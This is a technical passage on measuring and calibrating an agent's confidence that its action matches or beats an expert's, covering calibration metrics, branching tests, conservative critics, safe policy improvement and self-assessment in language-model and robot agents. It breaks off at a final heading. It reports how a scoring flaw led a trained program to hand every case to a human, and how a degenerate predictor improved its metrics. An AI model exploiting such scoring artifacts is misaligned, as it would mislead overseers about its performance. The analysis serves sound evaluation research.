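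Let $p(s)$ be the agent's stated probability that its action in state $s$ is at least as good as the expert's. The signal is calibrated if, among all states with the same rating, the claim is true in that proportion:

$$P\left(Q(s,a) \geq Q(s,a^E) \mid p(s) = p\right) = p$$

Both Q-values are the true values, and both must use the same stated continuation policy, because the answer can depend on who drives afterwards, as the fork showed.

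Q-values are also averages over chance, so the better action can lose most of the time. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one action earns 0.9 more than another with probability 0.11 and 0.1 less with probability 0.89. The first action earns 0.01 more on average but loses in 89 per cent of runs. A signal trained on which action wins each run would learn to output 0.11 for the action with the higher Q-value.

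Suppose the drone rates its command 0.9 in each of 100 states, and a test finds that it was right in 70 of them, meaning that its command was at least as good as the autopilot's. A *reliability diagram* groups states by rating and plots the share in which the agent was right against the average rating. The points for a calibrated signal lie on the diagonal. The drone's point lies below it, at 0.9 across and 0.7 up, so the drone is overconfident. With 100 states, a 95 per cent interval for the true share runs from about 0.61 to 0.79, which rules out 0.9. Seven right out of ten would be much weaker evidence, because a calibrated drone with the same rating would be right seven times or fewer about 7 per cent of the time.

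The *Brier score* condenses the errors into one number. With $y_i = 1$ if the agent was right in state $i$ and 0 if it was wrong,

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a good action and 0 for a bad one, so lower is better. If the signal outputs 0.9 in all 100 states and the agent's action is good in 70 of them, the score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, the same as for a signal that always outputs 0.5. An output of 0.7 would have reduced the score to 0.21. The remaining error arises because the signal gives the 70 good cases and the 30 bad ones the same probability.

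The self-assessment's *ranking accuracy* is how well its ratings separate the agent's right actions from its wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen state in which the agent is right has a higher rating than a randomly chosen state in which it is wrong, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

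Ranking depends only on the order of the ratings, so a signal can rank well and still be badly calibrated. Say the drone also states 0.8 in another 100 states and is right in only 20 of those. The table compares its signal with two others for the same 200 states:

| Stated probabilities | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | No | 0.75 | 0.385 |
| 0.7 and 0.2 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.185 |
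| 0.45 in every state | Yes | 0.50 | 0.248 |

The first two rank the states identically, but an operator who required a probability of at least 0.75 would rely on the drone in all 200 states with the first and in none with the second. The third is perfectly calibrated, since the drone was right in 90 of the 200 states, but it is useless for deciding when to intervene.

A critic's prediction error is a poor guide to how well it compares two commands, because an error shared by both ratings cancels out of the value gap. A critic that overrates both commands by 20 gets the gap exactly right, while one that overrates one command by 1 and underrates the other by 1 gets it wrong by 2. Liu and colleagues saw this in 120 training runs of a program that chose between actions for another agent. Within a run, the program's prediction loss was almost uncorrelated with the quality of its choices, and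 in 36 runs the choices improved while the loss got worse.

### Trying both actions from the same state

With a simulator, engineers can measure the value gap directly by letting the earlier one-step branches run on:

1. Make two copies of the complete state.
2. Execute the agent's action in one copy and the expert's in the other, for one step.
3. Let the same policy continue in both copies, with the same random seed, so that both drones meet the same gusts.
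4. Subtract the expert branch's return from the agent branch's.
5. Repeat with new seeds and average the differences.

The shared seed matters because it cancels much of the luck. The variance of a difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(G^a - G^E) = \mathrm{Var}(G^a) + \mathrm{Var}(G^E) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G^a, G^E).$$

If each return has a standard deviation of 10 and the two are unrelated, their difference has a standard deviation of about 14. If the same gusts help or hurt both branches, so that the returns have a correlation of 0.875, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 5. This benefit disappears if the branches start using the random numbers for different purposes, for example after one drone lands early. Assigning each gust to a fixed time prevents this.

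Even then, the test is expensive. Suppose the drone's command is better by 0.5 on average and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 5. A 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 0.5 needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 5}{0.5}\right)^2 \approx 384$$

pairs. Without shared seeds, it would need about 3,070. If each branch lasts 500 steps, 384 pairs take 384,000 simulated steps, or more than ten hours of flight at ten steps a second, for one state. And an interval of that width would just reach zero, so a real lead of 0.5 would go undetected about half the time. Detecting it in four tests out of five takes about 785 pairs.

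Running one pair in each of many states and recording only which branch won can be misleading. With a gap of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 5, the better command wins a single pair only 54 per cent of the time, so a signal that was right in every state would seem right in about half of them and look very overconfident on a reliability diagram. Average leads don't have this problem. If engineers collect 400 states in which the critic's estimate of the drone's lead is about 2, run one pair in each and find an average lead of 0.5, the critic overstates the lead by about 1.5 in states of that kind.

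Liu and colleagues ran this kind of branching test with a language-model agent that uses software tools on a user's behalf. At 1,036 decision points in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment, they copied the state and forced the agent to take a different permitted type of action in each copy for one turn: asking the user, looking something up, making a reversible change, or making an irreversible one. The same agent then finished the task in every copy, which gave 3,115 outcomes, one per forced action.

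The settings were meant to make the model choose its words without randomness, but when the procedure was repeated three times, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. A single run per action was therefore not enough to identify the best action in a given state, though the action that was best on average over all the decision points stayed the same.

### 6,771 identical decisions

A branching test can also fail in a way that more runs don't fix. Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in a simulation of customer service for a shop and an airline, where the agent could also hand the case to a human. To save computation, they stopped each branch after a fixed number of turns. The program they trained on these outcomes chose to hand the case over in all 6,771 test decisions.

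The program learned to hand over because of a flaw in the scoring. The environment scored only conversations that had ended naturally and gave zero to any that stopped early. Handing over ended the conversation at once, so it was the only action that could score above zero. The resulting behavior made it look as if the program had learned nothing, or as if the agent should never trust itself.

The drone's waypoint task could produce the same result. Suppose the test cuts off every branch after 40 steps. A command that leads to the waypoint in 50 steps would collect only the step penalties and score about −3.3, while a command that lands the drone immediately would end the episode and score about 0. Landing would therefore score higher than commands whose actual value is more than 56.

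Liu and colleagues considered labelling the cut-off branches as finished so that the environment would score them, but rejected this because it would fabricate data about when the agent chose to stop. They suggest that the problem could be fixed without fabricating data by running every branch to its natural end, or by scoring unfinished branches on what they have achieved so far and reporting the result as partial credit. They did neither. Engineers testing a critic might instead add its estimate of the remaining return at the cut-off, but the test would then depend partly on the critic being tested.

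A few comparisons with known answers can expose such faults with little effort. Comparing an action with itself should give a gap of about zero, and a clearly disastrous command should score worse than a sensible one. Liu and colleagues did something similar in their main experiments by running the unmodified agent twice, which showed how large a difference noise alone could produce.

### Without resets

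A real drone can't be returned to the same moment in a gust to try a different command, but its own flights can still show whether the critic overrates the commands it chose. Logs of the autopilot's flights can show whether the critic's values for the autopilot's commands, the other side of the value gap, are accurate, but only in states the autopilot visited and only when the autopilot stays in control afterward.

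Testing both sides directly requires occasional trials of the expert's command, such as the earlier ones at a random one per cent of steps. Because the steps are chosen at random, the states in which the drone uses the autopilot's command will on average resemble those in which it uses its own. The difference between the later returns therefore estimates the average value gap. If the returns have a standard deviation of 10, an interval of plus or minus 0.5 takes about 1,550 executions of the autopilot's command. At 360 an hour, that is a little over four hours of flight. In practice it would take considerably longer, because trials a few seconds apart share much of their outcome. This test gives only one average for all states, and ten points on a reliability diagram would take roughly ten times as long.

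### Adjusting the stated probability

Once engineers have test outcomes, they can correct the number without retraining the agent. The simplest recalibration replaces each rating with the frequency observed at that rating, so that 0.9 becomes 0.7. A smoother version fits a curve with two parameters, $u$ and $v$:

$$p' = \sigma\left(u \log\frac{p}{1-p} + v\right)$$

For the drone with ratings of 0.9 and 0.8, $u \approx 2.75$ and $v \approx -5.2$ change the ratings to 0.7 and 0.2. As long as $u$ is positive, recalibration corrects the stated probabilities without changing the order of the states.

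Recalibration also corrects the ratings only on average. Of the 100 states with a rating of 0.9, perhaps 80 were in still air, where the drone was right 64 times, and 20 were in a crosswind, where it was right 6 times. The new rating of 0.7 is too low in still air, where the true share is 0.8, and far too high in a crosswind, where it is 0.3. Engineers who know that wind matters can recalibrate separately for each condition if they have enough outcomes for each. They also have to recalibrate when the agent's policy changes, just as SafeDAgger retrains its classifier after every round.

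Recalibration must use outcomes from states that the signal wasn't trained on, and a moment right next to a training moment in the same flight is too similar to count. Liu and colleagues kept all variants of a task together in either the training set or the test set. On the 82 groups of related tasks they used in development, their program recognised when asking the user was the best action with an AUROC of 0.64. On 89 new groups, they couldn't distinguish its ranking from chance for any of the four types of action. Recalibration can't fix a signal that ranks states no better than chance, because the only calibrated rating would be the same number for every state.

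### Putting a lower bound on the gap

A designer who has a critic ensemble can require a safety margin that grows with the critics' disagreement. EDGE's gate subtracts such a margin from each action's rating separately, which tends to favour the agent in a query-only comparison. It is safer to compute the gap within each critic first and then apply the margin to the gap:

$$\Delta_i = Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a^E), \qquad \Delta_{\text{low}} = \bar{\Delta} - \kappa\,\mathrm{sd}(\Delta)$$

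For the three critics in the earlier example, the gaps are 9 − 6 = 3, 10 − 9 = 1 and 11 − 12 = −1, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. With $\kappa = 1$, the lower bound is −1, so the drone's action shouldn't be judged better than the expert's. Subtracting one standard deviation from each action's mean rating separately put the drone's action ahead by 3.

Engineers can also use outcomes to set $\kappa$, raising it until the agent's action proves at least as good as the expert's in a required proportion, such as 95 per cent, of the test states where $\Delta_{\text{low}}$ is positive. This also allows for errors that all the critics share, though those errors may be larger in new conditions than in the test.

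### Keeping the critic near known actions

Another approach is to avoid using the critic to evaluate actions for which it has little training data. *QF3* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to *flow policies*, which produce an action by moving random noise step by step towards a suitable command. The policy supplies the velocity (direction and speed) of this movement.

During training, the algorithm takes a recorded action $a_{\text{buf}}$ from memory, mixes it with noise and lets the policy predict the finished action in a single step. Let $\tau$ run from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished action), and let $\delta$ be the difference between the policy's velocity and the velocity that would lead exactly to the recorded action. The critic rates only

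$$\hat{a} = a_{\text{buf}} + (1-\tau)\,\mathrm{clip}(\delta, -\alpha, \alpha),$$

where the clip function cuts off any part of $\delta$ beyond $\pm\alpha$. The action that the critic rates is therefore never further than $(1-\tau)\alpha$ from the recorded one in any dimension.

Suppose the recorded thrust is 0.3, $\tau = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and the policy's prediction is 1.1. Then $\delta$ is 1, the clip reduces it to 0.5, and the critic rates a thrust of 0.7. Because this dimension has hit the limit, the critic's rating doesn't affect it in this update. Only the imitation part of the training does, by pulling the policy back towards 0.3.

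On a simulated humanoid, learning collapsed without the clip, even when the actor learned ten times more slowly. The clip also remained useful after the start of training. In two walking tasks, Kim and colleagues found 15 to 26 per cent of the action dimensions outside the limit at every check, even after the policies had become good. When they removed the clip while fine-tuning a robot arm that could already do its task, the arm's success rate dropped to nearly zero within 100,000 steps and then recovered.

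These experiments measured performance, so they don't show that the critic compared actions more accurately. The clip does make it harder for the actor to find commands that the critic overrates, and such commands are a main reason the critic wrongly scores the agent's action above the expert's. But the clip gives the critic no new data about the expert's command. A query-only drone could apply the same principle by comparing values only when the autopilot's command is close to one the drone has flown in a similar state, and reporting "unknown" otherwise.

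### What "calibrated" means in Cal-QL

Some methods change how the critic learns in the first place. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) trains a critic on recorded data and deliberately lowers its values for actions that the data don't support. It adds a penalty to the critic's usual loss, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}[Q(s,a)]\right)$$

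This lowers the values of the actions the agent would choose and raises those of the recorded ones. It counters overestimation, but the values can end up far below any return the agent would get.

*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) found that this causes problems once the agent starts to act. Suppose the drone has learned a manoeuvre worth 50, but the critic rates it at 10. While exploring, the drone tries a clumsy command that earns 20. The critic learns this value from experience and now rates the clumsy command above the manoeuvre, so the actor abandons the better manoeuvre. In the paper's experiments, performance fell when the agent began to act and recovered as the critic's values rose to a realistic level.

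Their remedy is a floor. In the part of the penalty that pushes values down, they replace $Q(s,a)$ with

$$\max\left(Q(s,a),\ V^{\mu}(s)\right),$$

where $V^{\mu}(s)$ is the value of a *reference policy* $\mu$, in practice the policy that produced the data. They estimate it from the returns in the recordings. Once a rating falls below the floor, the penalty stops lowering it. If the reference policy is worth 40 in the drone's state, the good manoeuvre keeps a rating of about 40 or more, and a command that earns 20 no longer looks better.

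Across 11 simulated tasks, CQL's average score rose from 42 to 71 out of 100 during this second stage of training, and Cal-QL's rose from 44 to 90. The floor mattered most when the recordings covered a narrow range of behaviour. With varied recordings, CQL's values were rarely too low, and the two methods did about equally well.

Nakamoto and colleagues call a critic *calibrated* with respect to $\mu$ if

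$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] \geq V^{\mu}(s)$$

in every recorded state. This is a different sense of the word from the one in a reliability diagram. It sets a minimum for a value and says nothing about frequencies. A critic that rated every action at a million would satisfy it, though Cal-QL's conservative penalty works against such values.

The floor could even make a trust signal misleading. If the expert produced the recordings, $V^{\mu}$ is the expert's own value. A signal that subtracts $V^{\mu}$ from the critic's rating of the agent's action would then seldom fall much below zero, even in states where the agent is plainly worse. Cal-QL is meant to keep an agent from unlearning good behaviour, so its critic would need a separate test before anyone used it to compare the agent with the expert.

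### A critic that argues against the agent

*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) takes nearly the opposite approach. In this method, known as ATAC, Cheng, Xie and colleagues train a critic to score the agent's actions as low as possible relative to the recorded ones, while still fitting the recorded rewards and transitions. They call this *relative pessimism*.

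Let $\mu$ again be the policy that produced the recordings, $f$ a candidate critic, and $f(s,\pi)$ its average rating of the agent's actions in state $s$. The agent's average lead in the recorded states, according to this critic, is

$$L(\pi,f) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\right].$$

ATAC's critic minimises $L(\pi,f) + \beta\,E(\pi,f)$, where $L$ is the agent's estimated lead over the recorded behaviour, $E$ is the critic's average squared inconsistency with the recorded steps, and $\beta$ sets how closely the critic must fit those steps. The actor then looks for the policy with the largest lead under the critic chosen in response to it. If three critics fit the recordings equally well and put the agent's lead at +4, +1 and −2, ATAC uses the −2. A policy that copies the recorded behaviour has a lead of zero under every critic, so the agent would do better to copy.

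That fallback is the core of the guarantee. By the performance difference lemma, with the roles arranged as in the second calculation for the fork, the agent's true advantage in total return is

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[Q_\pi(s,\pi) - Q_\pi(s,a)\right].$$

The true Q-function $Q_\pi$ fits the recordings perfectly. If it is among the critics available to ATAC, the critic ATAC chooses gives a lead no larger than the true one. Copying $\mu$ gives a lead of at least zero, so the policy with the largest lead must be at least as good as $\mu$ for every $\beta \geq 0$.

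The argument assumes that the available critics include the true Q-function of every policy under consideration, that those policies include $\mu$, and that the algorithm finds the exact solution with unlimited data. Cheng and colleagues prove that with limited data, the learned policy is, with high probability, worse than $\mu$ by at most an amount that shrinks as data accumulate, plus any loss from the actor's imperfect optimisation.

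Cheng and colleagues also tested a version of ATAC that uses neural networks, to which the theorem applies only loosely. On one dataset from a simulated hopping robot, it beat the recorded behaviour for values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10. It did worse than the recorded behaviour on all eight datasets of hand movements based on human demonstrations or programs that copied them. In a task with a pen, the human behaviour scored 207.8 and ATAC scored 53.1. The other learning methods tested didn't beat the human behaviour either. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the second condition failed because people's actions depended on earlier events as well as the current state, and none of the available policies could reproduce that.

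For a query-only drone, the guarantee also depends on whose flights are in the log. If the drone flew them all, $\mu$ is the drone's own earlier policy, and the drone could do at least as well as that and still fly worse than the autopilot. The guarantee compares the drone with the autopilot only if the autopilot flew the logged flights.

### Approving a whole policy

ATAC changes the training so that the result should be safe. Engineers can instead let any algorithm propose a policy and then decide whether the evidence is good enough to use it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, describe a procedure for this. The user chooses a minimum performance, which could be the expert's average return, and an acceptable error probability $\delta$:

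1. The algorithm sets aside four fifths of the recorded runs for testing.
2. It searches for a promising policy using the remaining fifth.
3. It uses the test runs to calculate a lower confidence bound on that policy's average return.
4. If the bound reaches the minimum, it returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The algorithm then returns a policy below the minimum with probability at most $\delta$. This bound requires separate test data. If the algorithm tested two policies on the same data with $\delta = 0.05$ and returned either one that passed, its error rate could be as high as 10 per cent, and a search usually tries many more than two policies.

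Nobody has to fly the new policy to calculate the bound. The same three researchers had introduced this kind of estimate in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). It weights the return $R$ of each recorded run by how much more or less likely the new policy $\pi$ would have been to take the recorded actions than the policy $\pi_b$ that took them:

$$\hat{J}(\pi) = R \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

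The weights are correct on average but can become very large. If the new policy gives each recorded action a probability of 0.6 and the old policy gave it 0.5, a run of 100 steps has a weight of $1.2^{100}$, or about 83 million. A few runs can then dominate the estimate. The method is also of little use for a deterministic drone, which has only tried the commands its own policy chose. Runs that the new policy could not have produced get a weight of zero, so the estimate is too low, and the algorithm tends to find no solution.

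Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to calculate the bound. One makes no further assumptions and is very conservative. In a simulated check with an allowed error rate of 5 per cent, it made no errors in 100,000 trials. The other two give tighter bounds but rely on approximations, so their error rate can exceed the allowed rate $\delta$.

The guarantee also weakens with repeated use. The original paper gave $2\delta$ as the upper limit on the chance of at least one bad policy in $k$ rounds of improvement, and Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to $k\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 50 per cent after ten rounds and 100 per cent after twenty, at which point it guarantees nothing.

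### Copying the expert where data are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents SPIBB, an algorithm that limits where a new policy can differ from the existing one, the baseline, rather than accepting or rejecting the whole policy. SPIBB counts how often each action appears in the data for each state. If the count is below a threshold $N$, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the baseline does. To improve on the baseline, the new policy can change only the probabilities of the other actions.

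Suppose the baseline chooses among four commands in some state, and the threshold is 10. The last column shows a variant that may lower the probability of a rare command but never raise it:

| Command | Times in the data | Critic's rating | Baseline | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| C | 3 | 12 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D | 2 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

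Command C has the highest rating, so an ordinary algorithm would always choose it. Neither version makes the command more likely, because the rating is based on three observations.

Laroche and colleagues tested this on a 25-cell grid with 100,000 randomly generated datasets. Ordinary learning improved on the baseline on average, but it often produced disastrous policies because it chose actions based on good results that appeared only once or twice in the data. The variant outperformed the baseline even when averaged over the worst one per cent of runs. For a simulated helicopter task, where states almost never repeat, the researchers replaced the counts with a measure of how many similar states the data contained. SPIBB still outperformed the baseline, while ordinary deep Q-learning did worse. A follow-up, *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), reports that a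 version without the all-or-nothing threshold improved both safety and average performance in a comparison with $N = 10$.

Only the first version has a proof that, with high probability, the new policy is not much worse than the baseline. The experiments used thresholds such as 10 and 20, far below what the theory requires. For the 25-cell grid, with an allowed loss of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula that Laroche and colleagues start from requires about 8 million observations of every action in every cell. The good results are therefore evidence that the rule works in these tasks. The proof explains why the rule should work, but its guarantee does not cover the thresholds used in the experiments.

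High-confidence policy improvement needs no model of the environment and no counts, but the data it requires can grow exponentially with the length of a run. SPIBB works better on long runs and can improve the policy in some states while leaving it unchanged in others, but it requires the baseline's action probabilities. Unlike a query-only comparison, its finished policy carries out the baseline's choices wherever data are scarce. A drone that is only allowed to query its autopilot could use the counts to decide when to imitate it.

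### From an average to a single command

The guarantees for ATAC, high-confidence policy improvement and SPIBB all concern average return, so they don't rule out a large loss on a particular flight. A drone could earn 1 more than the autopilot in 99 flights out of 100 and 50 less in the other, and its average would still be higher by 0.49. The guarantees also don't rule out bad commands within a good flight, because a command that loses 5 may be followed by others that gain 8.

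The implication does hold in the other direction, as in rollout, but proving that the drone's command is no worse in every state takes far more evidence than proving that it is no worse on average. If engineers tested 10,000 states and each test had a 5 per cent chance of error, up to 500 results could be wrong. To keep the chance of any error below 5 per cent, each test could have at most a 1 in 200,000 chance of error. In the example with a standard deviation of 5, this raises the number of paired runs per state from 384 to about 2,100, or about 21 million in total. The drone would still meet states in flight that nobody had tested.

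## Do language-model and robot agents know when their own actions are good?

A drone flies through states that resemble one another, but an agent built on a language model has less relevant experience to draw on, because each task is worded differently and every website or folder of files is different. It produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its action may be a shell command, a click on a web page or a complete solution to a maths problem. Some vision-language-action models produce robot movements in the same way, using tokens that stand for motor commands.

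The reference also changes, because few of these tasks have anything like an autopilot that can supply a command at every step. Researchers instead use a stronger model's solution, a *verifier* (a program that checks the result, for example by running tests), or a *hindsight judge* (a language model that reads the record of a finished task and decides which steps helped). Only the stronger model is a reference expert, because it supplies an alternative action, whereas verifiers and judges rate what the agent did.

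Without an expert, the agent can only estimate whether its action will work, not whether it is better than an expert's. On a hard task, an agent with a 30 per cent chance of success is a better choice than an expert with a 10 per cent chance, even though the agent will probably fail. If the task is easy and the agent has a 90 per cent chance, it will probably succeed, but an expert with a 99 per cent chance is still the better choice.

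### Stated confidence and token probabilities

The most direct way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to ask it for a number. Another way is to average the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its action. The model has already computed these probabilities, but like a policy's entropy, they measure only how strongly it favors particular actions, and they can be low just because several commands would do the same thing.

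Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared such estimates in *Critic Experience Bank*, using tasks on websites, phone apps and a command line. Before each action, a language model estimated the probability that the action would advance the task. They call this model a critic, though it predicts progress rather than future reward. No expert acts or gives advice while the agent works.

The table gives results for one model, GPT-5.4, on recorded web and phone tasks. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency, so lower is better.

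| Source of confidence | Web: AUROC | Web: calibration error | Phone: AUROC | Phone: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.340 | 0.707 | 0.683 | 0.233 |
| A stated number | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.762 | 0.216 |
| A stated number after written reasoning | 0.596 | 0.459 | 0.765 | 0.199 |
| Critic Experience Bank | 0.704 | 0.176 | 0.776 | 0.183 |

On the web tasks, token probabilities were worse than chance, so the model tended to assign higher probabilities to its wrong steps than to its right ones. The same measure was fairly informative on the phone tasks, so a confidence measure that works in one setting may not work in another. The second row is not strictly comparable with the others because that method rated actions it had generated itself.

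The method in the last row gives the critic a memory of its earlier judgements:

1. The critic rates each action before the agent executes it.
2. After the task, a hindsight judge reads the whole record five times and labels each action productive or unproductive by majority vote.
3. The bank stores the action, its context, the feedback that followed, the label and the critic's original rating.
4. For each new action, a search finds the two productive and two unproductive records with the most similar wording and adds them to the critic's prompt.

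The model's weights never change. Removing the bank raised the calibration error on the web tasks from 0.176 to 0.318. With only productive records in the bank, the error was 0.241, plausibly because the critic then had only examples of similar actions that had worked.

No expert takes part, but the web test labels rely on something similar, a recorded reference action for each step. A step counted as right only if it matched that action, and only 19.4 per cent did. As in the obstacle problem, a different but equally good click counted as a mistake. Zeng and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a language model as a more lenient judge. Their method's AUROC on the web tasks rose to 0.835, and its calibration error fell to 0.076. But a language model had also labelled the records in the bank, so the two sets of labels may share errors.

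Better ratings helped less than these figures suggest when Zeng and colleagues used them to direct a reviewer. In a simulation, the reviewer corrected the three lowest-rated steps in each web task, and the task counted as a success if every step was then right. Success rose from 2.1 per cent without review to 23.7 per cent with ratings from the experience bank, compared with 22.6 per cent with ratings stated as numbers after written reasoning. A reviewer who always found the wrong steps would have reached 34.9 per cent. The simulation assumed that correcting a step would not change the later ones, which is unlikely on a real website.

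### Predicting success from activations

A language model's *activations* are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something from activations. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained probes to predict whether a coding agent had completed its task. They used three models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks involving shell commands, database queries and short Python programs. The outcomes came from automatic checks, and no expert was involved.

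The main probe averages the activations at the end of each action over the whole attempt and compresses the result to 64 numbers. A logistic regression then estimates the probability of success from these numbers. Another method uses 28 measurements of how the activations change from step to step. In all nine combinations of model and task, one of these two methods had the best AUROC. The main probe scored between 0.65 and 0.84, while token probabilities scored between 0.45 and 0.70.

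However, token probabilities sometimes had the lowest calibration error, because Mammen and colleagues had recalibrated them on other tasks. For one model on the Python tasks, the error was only 0.002, but the AUROC was 0.52, so the probabilities were almost useless for telling successes from failures.

The probes show that the activations contain information about success, but the agents did not use it. The probes rate complete attempts, so an operator can use them to choose which results to check, but they don't identify the action that went wrong, and their rating comes too late to prevent it. They may also partly be detecting the difficulty of the task. A probe that had only learned to recognise hard database queries would still get a good AUROC, though an expert may find those queries just as hard.

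### Changing a robot's confidence

Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, trained a robot model, OpenVLA-7B, so that its own token probabilities would distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. This training changes the model, whereas a probe does not. OpenVLA-7B outputs seven tokens for each movement, and its confidence $c$ is the average probability of the tokens it selects. The model had originally learned from demonstrations, but the new training used only the outcomes of the robot's own attempts, with no expert for comparison.

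The algorithm pairs a moment from a successful attempt with one from a failed attempt at the same task, after about the same fraction of the total time. The loss for the pair is

$$L = \left[\max\left(0,\ 0.2 - c^{+} + c^{-}\right)\right]^2,$$

where $c^{+}$ is the confidence in the successful attempt and $c^{-}$ the confidence in the failed one. If these are 0.70 and 0.65, the loss is $0.15^2$, or about 0.02. It falls to zero once the successful attempt leads by 0.2.

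Before this training, the robot's confidence had an AUROC of 0.45 on 100 simulated test cases, slightly worse than chance. Afterwards, it averaged 0.74 over three training runs. Godwin summarized the token probabilities slightly differently before and after training, but with the earlier method used for both, the AUROC still rose to 0.73.

The robot's success rate fell from 58 to 55 per cent. With 100 cases this could be chance, but the training could plausibly have caused it. The robot executes the tokens with the highest probabilities, so training that changes those probabilities can also change its movements. The training loss also lowers the confidence of good movements from failed attempts, because each label applies to a whole attempt.

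A linear probe on the untouched model reached an AUROC of 0.64. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between retraining the robot and using the probe runs from −0.01 to 0.20, so retraining may not be better. The probe can't affect the robot's movements, so it is the safer choice unless a larger test shows a clear advantage for retraining.

### Learning from wrong predictions

Reinforcement learning normally treats two failures alike even if the agent predicted one and not the other. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, give them different weights. After a language model has produced an action, a second prompt asks the same model whether the action will succeed. A verifier or judge then determines the outcome, which puts each attempt into one of four cells:

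| Prediction | Attempt succeeds | Attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Confident success | Overconfident failure |
| Failure | Underconfident success | Aware failure |

The model can also answer that it is uncertain. The training loss for each attempt becomes

$$L' = (1 + \alpha\,\xi)\,L,$$

where $\xi$ is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. With $\alpha = 1$, attempts with wrong predictions count double. The method includes no separate reward for accurate predictions. It relies on the fact that the same network makes the predictions and chooses the actions, so training on the actions changes both. No expert is involved.

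Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on science questions and on tasks that require software tools. They compared their rule with extra weight for a random selection of attempts and with extra weight for all failures. The table shows the share of predicted successes that were in fact failures, averaged over the last five training steps:

| Attempts with extra weight | Science questions | Tool use |
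|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 40.7% |
| Random selection | 33.3% | 36.3% |
| All failures | 25.0% | 39.3% |
| Wrong predictions, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 20.9% | 36.2% |
| Wrong predictions, $\alpha = 1$ | 23.9% | 33.6% |
| Wrong predictions, $\alpha = 2$ | 24.9% | 38.2% |

The best setting of the new rule had the lowest share on both tasks, but not by much. On the science questions, giving extra weight to all failures did nearly as well as two of the rule's three settings. On tool use, random selection matched one setting and beat another.

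On the science questions with $\alpha = 1$, the share of overconfident failures among predicted successes fell from 73.2 to 23.9 per cent during training. But the model rarely predicted failure at any point in training. When a model predicts success almost every time, its share of overconfident failures is about the same as the share of all its attempts that fail. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from better answers, and is little evidence of whether the model learned to recognise bad ones.

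#### Failures that no prediction could avoid

Some wrong predictions are unavoidable because the agent lacks information that the judge has. Let $y$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let $c$ be what becomes known only after the action. Zhang and colleagues divide the uncertainty about the outcome into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid s,a,c)\right] + \mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[y \mid s,a,c]\right)$$

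Both terms on the right are for a fixed state and action. The first is the randomness that remains after $c$ is known, and the second is the uncertainty that knowing $c$ would remove.

Suppose a command works only if a certain file exists, and the file exists in 70 per cent of cases. The total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, all of it in the second term. The best available prediction is "success", which is wrong 30 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues expect the extra weights to disappear as the model's predictions improve, but here they would remain however well it assessed itself. The extra weight could still be useful if the agent learned to check for the file first, but less so if it had no way to check.

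#### Too much doubt

The pattern reversed in longer conversations, where the model acted as a personal assistant to a simulated user and another language model judged its work. Overconfident failures were only 4 to 5 per cent of attempts, while underconfident successes were 14 to 35 per cent, depending on the training method.

With $\alpha = 1$, the share of correct predictions rose under all three training methods. In the clearest case, it rose from 62.8 to 81.9 per cent and the average task score rose from 54.0 to 69.3, so the rule seems to have helped with both.

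With $\alpha = 2$, one of the three methods produced a model that predicted failure almost every time. Only 2.5 per cent of its few predicted successes were failures, the lowest share for that method, and 84.0 per cent of its predictions were correct, compared with 83.5 per cent without the extra weights. Both measures improved slightly even though the model had almost stopped distinguishing good attempts from bad ones, which would have shown up as an AUROC near 0.5.

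### When self-ratings become rewards

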